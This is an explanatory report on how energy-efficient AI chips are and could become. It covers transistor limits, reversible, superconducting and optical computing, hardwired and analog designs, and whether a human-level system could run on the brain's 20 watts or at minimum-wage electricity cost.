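Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have kept up the faster rate. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that operations per joule rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two. The remaining 15-fold gain averages 40% a year, but efficiency hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, then rose more than fivefold by 2025.

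These figures all describe peak performance. *CEO-DC* (2025) instead used results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests in which companies train real models. Energy efficiency doubled every 23 months on average, and every 10 to 18 months for the three largest language models. Real training also benefits from better software, which may explain the faster progress. However, some of these trends rest on only two or three results.

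Lower precision has also helped. Zheng and colleagues found that energy per operation fell by 31% a year at 16 bits and 42% at the lowest precision each chip supports. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 4 to 8 bits common today, so the gains from lowering precision can't continue for much longer.

Better transistors may contribute less than design does. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a manufacturing process up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. That is an improvement of up to about 11% a year. Chips made with the new process could be on the market within five years.

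### How far ordinary chips can go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the highest efficiency that conventional transistors could reach. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

**Energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²**

One estimate assumes that a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches, each using 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The lower energy is ten times the Landauer limit, to keep the bits reliable. The estimate also assumes one wire per switch and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. With every input in the middle of its range, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

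They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one, so the limit at 16 bits is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement.

This limit covers only arithmetic. The model includes the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the longer ones to memory, so a chip that reached the limit would still use extra energy on weights unless it could avoid fetching them from memory.

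*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a more pessimistic limit for conventional chips, a minimum of about 100 femtojoules per operation. Newer hardware already uses less than that at low precision. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre full of its Vera Rubin systems can do 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second, which is 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule, or 71 femtojoules each. This is still more than 300 times less efficient than Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's limit. At 16 bits, the same data centre does only 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, or about 625 femtojoules each.

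### When would chips reach the brain's efficiency?

To reach 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule at 16 bits, chips need to become 22 times as efficient as the B200. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from 2024, they would get there in about 2033. At 31% a year, it would be about 2036. At 4 bits, chips need to become 3.6 times as efficient as Vera Rubin, which would take about four years from 2026 at 40% a year.

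The table uses 40% a year and repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain. The last row is from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), which assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Brain's operations per joule | Chips at 16 bits | Chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹¹ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | already passed | already passed |
| 5 × 10¹³ (central estimate) | about 2033 | about 2030 |
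| 5 × 10¹⁵ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | beyond the likely limit | just beyond the likely limit |
| 4 × 10¹⁶ (10¹⁸ operations per second) | beyond the likely limit | beyond the likely limit |

The choice of brain estimate matters far more than the exact rate of progress. Under the central estimate, the limit on conventional chips is unlikely to stop them from matching the brain's efficiency. Even if that limit is five times lower than Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, it is still 5.8 × 10¹³ at 16 bits. Under the two highest brain estimates, conventional chips would probably stop improving before they matched the brain.

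These dates assume that chips do arithmetic at full speed. By the earlier estimates, an H100 running gpt-oss-120b for one person performs about 8 billion operations per joule, which is less than a hundredth of the chip's peak efficiency and about 1/6,000 of the central estimate for the brain.

### Reversible computing

An ordinary chip stores a 1 by charging a wire and turns that energy into heat when it clears the wire. A reversible chip returns most of the charge to its power supply and uses it again. To do this it has to charge and discharge its wires gradually, in what engineers call adiabatic operation. The energy lost each time is roughly:

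**energy lost = (R × C ÷ t) × C × V²**

Here *R* is the resistance, *C* the capacitance, *V* the voltage and *t* the time allowed. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth. But the chip also does a tenth as much work per second, so the same output requires ten times as many chips.

The chip also has to avoid losing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that a circuit can recover its charge only by reversing the computation, which is impossible if the inputs have been lost. The circuit then loses the full energy of an ordinary switch, far more than the Landauer limit. Reversible circuits therefore keep extra results and later run the calculation backwards to clear them, which takes more circuitry and more steps. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible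 Logic* (2026) also predicts that converting an ordinary chip to reversible logic would make it larger.

The British start-up Vaire has built a test chip, Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares it to a pendulum because energy moves back and forth between the circuits and a power supply on the same chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives its energy-recovery factor as 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saved 29%, close to the 30% reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple and concentrated on the power supply.

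That is far short of the theoretical gain of up to 4,000 times reported by FirstPrinciples, which also says Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. One per cent of that gain, a factor of 40, would make the H100's arithmetic as energy-efficient as the central estimate for the brain. Frank was more cautious in 2020, when he told Open Philanthropy that the transition might take decades even after researchers had solved the basic problems. He also said the field had received only tens of millions of dollars, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

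### Superconducting and optical computing

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so they could greatly reduce the energy lost in wires, but most need extreme cold. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C (about 4 kelvin) and uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to switch. The Landauer limit is 75 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature.

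The refrigerator cancels that advantage. Even a perfect one needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. Adding the original joule gives 75, the same factor gained from the cold. Real refrigerators need several times more work. If a real one needed 500 joules per joule of heat, the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips would shrink to about 2,000-fold. That would still be an enormous gain, but the device is a single memory bit, and a processor would also need logic and connections to room-temperature equipment. DaemonicSigil suggests using superconductors that work at about 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where a perfect refrigerator needs only 3 joules of work per joule of heat.

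Light can carry data over long distances with little loss. But Cannell points out that its wavelength is about 1,000 times that of the electrons in a chip, which makes optical parts too bulky for the short connections that use most of a chip's energy. Optical arithmetic also has to convert signals to and from electrical form, a step similar to the conversion that analog crossbars need.

Companies already use light to connect chips. Google's supercomputers have had optical switches since TPU v4 in 2021. The switches use tiny mirrors to redirect beams between groups of 64 chips, mainly to work around faulty machines. Within each rack, Google still uses electrical cables because they offer the best performance for their cost. Nvidia's new Spectrum-6 network switch has optical parts in the same package as the chip, according to Hashrate Index. Better links can save only the energy used for communication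 between chips, which accounts for 16% of the chips' power in Liu and colleagues' hardwired design.

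## Could the savings add up to a human-level system on 20 watts?

In theory, a shared system could run gpt-oss-120b on about 32 watts per user. A stand-alone machine could run it on an average of 20 watts, but only if its idle circuits used almost no power or it could switch itself off between bursts of work. Nobody has built either machine, and gpt-oss-120b falls short of human-level AI. Designers can't multiply all the savings together to reach 20 watts, because many of them cut the same energy use.

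### Why the savings don't multiply

An H100 running gpt-oss-120b for one user needs about 1.3 joules per token. Serving 100 users at once cuts this by a factor of up to 19, and Liu and colleagues' hardwired chips cut it by a factor of 65, to about 20 millijoules. The two savings can't be multiplied to reach about 1 millijoule per token, because the factor of 65 already assumes a full load of 216 conversations.

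About 99% of the H100's 1.3 joules goes to fetching weights and to idle power. Batching, hardwiring and analog memory all cut this same part, so once a designer has removed it with one method, the others have little left to save.

| Method | Energy saving | Evidence | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching 100 requests | 7–19 times | Estimated from measurements of H100s | Every method that avoids fetching weights |
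| Digital memory beside computation (NorthPole) | 28 times against a GPU with one request, 2.2 times against a busy one | Measured, with assumed GPU power | Batching, quantisation |
| Spikes | About 2 times less circuit power | Simulated | Quantisation, mixture of experts |
| Analog in-memory computing | 40–1,000 times | Projected from simulations | Batching, hardwiring, quantisation |
| Hardwired weights (HC1) | 90–260 times with one user, 3–5 times against a busy GPU | Outsiders checked the speed but not the power | Batching, analog memory, quantisation |
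| Mixture of experts | 2.6 times less arithmetic than an equally good dense model | Calculated from model sizes | Spikes; also makes batching less effective |
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | Up to 4 times less data to fetch | Measured file sizes | Hardwiring and analog memory, which already use about 4 bits |
| Smaller model (gpt-oss-20b instead of gpt-oss-120b) | 1.4 times less arithmetic | Calculated from model sizes | Few, but longer answers can cancel it |

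Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but doesn't make a hardwired chip smaller. The chip needs circuits for all the weights, and idle circuits still cost money and leak current.

Some savings multiply. If a model learns to solve a problem in half as many tokens, it uses about half the energy on any chip. Better transistors also save energy on nearly everything a chip does, including the KV cache and communication, which use most of the energy once the weights need little.

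### A shared system

Liu and colleagues' design would draw 6.9 kilowatts while serving 216 conversations at once, or 32 watts each. Liu and colleagues assume that cooling and power supply add another 40%, which raises the figure to 45 watts. Each conversation would get about 1,160 tokens per second, roughly 350 times as fast as a person speaks.

Few people need text that quickly. If the system could serve about 12,500 people at once, at 20 tokens per second each, it would use less than 1 watt per person. But their KV caches would take up around 1,000 gigabytes, even at only 2,000 tokens per person. The design has 5 gigabytes of on-chip memory for them, so nearly all the caches would have to go in HBM.

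Long texts slow the system down much more. At gpt-oss-120b's maximum length, the system must reread a 4.8-gigabyte cache for every token. If the 16 chips had HBM as fast as an H100's, they could together read a cache that size about 11,000 times per second. Each of the 216 users would then get about 50 tokens per second instead of 1,160, while the system used roughly the same power.

These figures depend on a simulation. If the finished system used seven times its estimated energy, as the 24-chip Loihi 2 system did, each conversation would take about 220 watts before cooling. A better model would probably need more energy too. Inkling 2 Small uses 3.3 times as many weights per token as gpt-oss-120b. If energy per token rose in proportion, 32 watts would generate about 350 tokens per second.

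But a shared system may not need hardwired weights to get close to a brain's power use. Nvidia's GB300 already runs coding agents on 28 to 40 watts each, including estimated cooling and other equipment, though at only about 20 tokens per second. The hardwired design would mainly make them faster.

### A stand-alone machine

A machine with one user draws power even when most of its circuits have nothing to do:

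**Power = idle power + energy per token × tokens per second**

When the hardwired design handles only one conversation, 215 of its 216 stages are idle at any moment but still leak some current. Liu and colleagues' power breakdown combines leakage with the energy for computing, so the table uses three assumed values for idle power, each a percentage of the 4.9 kilowatts the chips draw under full load.

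The table assumes that chip area and idle power rise with the total number of weights, and energy per token rises with the number of active weights. The baseline is 20 millijoules per token for gpt-oss-120b. Each entry is the speed the machine could sustain on 20 watts, or its idle power if that alone exceeds 20 watts.

| Model | Chip area | 0.1% idle power | 1% idle power | 10% idle power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
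| gpt-oss-20b (21 billion weights) | 24 cm² | over 1,000 tokens/s | 800 tokens/s | 88 W |
| gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) | 132 cm² | 770 tokens/s | 49 W | 490 W |
| Inkling 2 Small (594 billion) | 670 cm² | 25 W | 250 W | 2,500 W |

Whether the machine fits the 20-watt budget depends more on idle power and model size than on the chip's efficiency while working. If gpt-oss-120b used seven times as much energy per token, the machine in the 0.1% column would still generate about 110 tokens per second. But if the machine's idle power were ten times higher, it would exceed 20 watts even when generating no tokens.

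Long texts would slow the machine but don't rule it out. At the maximum length, reading the cache from HBM would add about 0.13 joules per token and cut the speed from 770 tokens per second to about 100.

Nobody knows how many weights a human-level model needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared part of the cortex with a language model and estimated that an adult brain has learned no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At the 2 bits per weight found in *Physics of Language Models*, 10 gigabytes would take 40 billion weights and 100 gigabytes 400 billion. The smaller model might fit the 20-watt budget with 1% idle power, while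 the larger one would need about 0.1%.

Analog memory could also hold the weights without power, but current chips hold very few. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) describes the MLX300, whose design TetraMem has just sent for manufacture. Each chip holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, so gpt-oss-120b would need about 1,800 chips. A 20-watt limit would leave each chip only 11 milliwatts on average. Storage is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic, because at the company's target of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule, the arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.2 millijoules.

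### Running slowly or in short bursts

Running a leaky chip slowly doesn't save much energy, because it leaks for longer while it generates each token. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage, which saves switching energy, but beyond some point the extra leakage outweighs the saving.

Short bursts work better if the machine can switch off completely in between. Hardwired weights make this easier because they don't need power to keep their values. Suppose the gpt-oss-120b machine has 10% idle power. It draws about 515 watts while working, so if it is off between bursts, it can average 20 watts by running 4% of the time, or 40 milliseconds in every second. It would still write an average of 45 tokens per second.

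The same calculation works for other systems with one user:

| System | Joules per token | Tokens per second on an average of 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 with Llama 3.1 8B (company's power figure) | 0.012 | 1,700 |
| Hardwired gpt-oss-120b with 10% idle power | 0.45 | 45 |
| 35 Taalas cards with DeepSeek R1 (simulated speed, assumed power) | 0.6 | 34 |
| H100 with gpt-oss-120b (estimate) | 1.3 | 15 |
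| Hardwired gpt-oss-120b drawing full power throughout | 4.3 | 5 |

Hausfather's median session with a coding agent involved ten million tokens, of which about 40,000 were newly written and 360,000 were new input. If that session replaced four hours of a person's work, the machine would have to process about 28 new tokens per second to match the person's pace. Even rereading the longest possible gpt-oss-120b cache for each new token would add less than 4 watts.

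By this measure, two of the larger hardwired systems could just about match a person's pace on 20 watts. The H100 might do better than its figure in the table, because most of the session's new tokens are input, which it can read in batches. But none of these models is as good as the one Hausfather used, and a weaker model might need many more tokens or fail altogether.

Bursts also create engineering problems. The power supply has to deliver hundreds of watts for a few hundredths of a second, and waking the chips takes time and energy. The KV cache has to be kept in memory that stays on or copied to flash. A robot can't stop balancing while its main chips are off, so it would need a small processor that runs all the time.

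### Does AI need to be as efficient as a brain?

Byrnes argued in an online discussion that even if a human-level AI used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage.

Ten thousand times a brain's power is 200 kilowatts. Running at that power costs about $19 an hour for an industrial customer and $29 for a commercial one, at the average US prices for August 2026 in the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). For comparison, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour (U.S. Department of Labor, *State Minimum Wage Laws*, 2026), and the minimum wage in Washington, DC, one of the highest in the country, is $17.95 (Employment Law Worldview, *2026 Minimum Wage Chart*, 2026).

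So the claim now narrowly fails at average prices. At the industrial price, a machine can use up to about 3,800 times a brain's power before its electricity costs more than the federal minimum wage, and about 9,300 times before it costs more than the Washington wage.

Chips cost far more than the electricity they use. In Liu and colleagues' estimate for 10,000 H100s, electricity is only 9% of the cost over three years. Each H100 costs about $2 an hour in total and uses 1.8 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A 200-kilowatt system would therefore have about 110 H100s and cost $220 an hour. With hardware included, the AI costs less than the federal minimum wage only if it uses no more than about 330 times a brain's power, and less than the Washington wage only up to about 800 times.

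That still leaves a wide margin, because Hausfather's median session used about 7.5 times as much energy as a brain would use in four hours, and skilled programmers earn far more than the minimum wage. Renting eight A100 GPUs cost less than $10 an hour in 2023, and Byrnes similarly argues that being able to run any number of brilliant scientists at that price would transform the world, even if chips never improved again.

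Power supply becomes a problem when there are a very large number of systems. US customers used an average of about 480 gigawatts of electricity from January to August 2026, according to EIA sales figures. The table shows how much power 100 million AI systems would need if they all ran continuously.

| Power per system | Compared with a brain | Power for 100 million | Share of US electricity use |
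|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 1 | 2 GW | 0.4% |
| 45 W (hardwired design, with cooling) | 2 times | 4.5 GW | 0.9% |
| 1.8 kW (one H100, with server and cooling) | 90 times | 180 GW | 38% |
| 200 kW | 10,000 times | 20,000 GW | 42 times |

All the electricity sold in the United States would run only 2.4 million systems that each used 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times a brain's power. A country could therefore power a few human-level systems at almost any plausible efficiency, but it could give one to every worker only if each system used far less than that.

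Portable machines have a much tighter power limit. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 20-watt computer for 50 hours but a 1.8-kilowatt one for only 33 minutes. A portable computer would also have to shed its heat without a data centre's cooling.

However, a robot doesn't have to carry all the hardware that controls it. Byrnes describes robots that a server controls remotely. Many robots could then share one efficient data centre, and each would carry only enough computing hardware to move safely. This wouldn't suit robots that work without a reliable connection or have to react before a message could reach the server and return, so matching the brain's power use matters a great deal for them.

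### Who is trying to match the brain?

Some researchers want AI to copy more of the brain's methods. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe biological principles that might help. They stress that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI to learn and adapt over a lifetime. The earlier training figures support that, although finished models come much closer to the brain's energy use when they answer questions.

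Scientists at Princeton have built living neurons into a computer, according to *Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (5 December 2026).

One of the most ambitious commercial promises comes from the start-up Unconventional AI, whose founder, Naveen Rao, says its approach could eventually cut power use by a factor of 1,000. Its investor Lightspeed describes the goal as "biology-scale efficiency". Lightspeed's *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with more than a kilowatt for one of Nvidia's latest GPUs, although a GPU can serve many people at once. Unconventional AI has raised $475 million, but The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* reports that it has not built a chip or said when one will be on sale.

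The company wants to replace digital arithmetic with oscillators, circuits whose signals rise and fall in a regular cycle. When two oscillators are connected, each pulls the other towards its own rhythm. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* explains how the company's first model, Un-0, uses this effect to make a picture:

1. The model sets thousands of oscillators to random points in their cycles.
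2. It sets a smaller control group to a pattern that stands for a type of picture, such as a train.
3. The control group pulls the others towards a new pattern, through connections whose strengths the model learned in training.
4. The model records where each oscillator is in its cycle, and a decoder turns those numbers into coloured pixels.

Un-0 runs as a simulation on ordinary computers, so it shows that the method can make pictures but not how much energy it would save. The pictures are also tiny, at 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels in the versions listed on Unconventional's model page, *Un-0*.

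Researchers score such models by how much their pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On the smaller images, Un-0's score improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096. Live Science compares Un-0's results to those of early image generators, and the company says conventional generators still make better pictures and use their parameters more efficiently.

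Even if the oscillators worked as well as Rao hopes, a complete machine would save a smaller share of its energy than the oscillators alone, because the decoder, the memory and the links between chips would still need energy. The same is true of analog crossbars. Running a language model would be a harder test than working with small pictures, because the model also has to keep track of a long and growing text.
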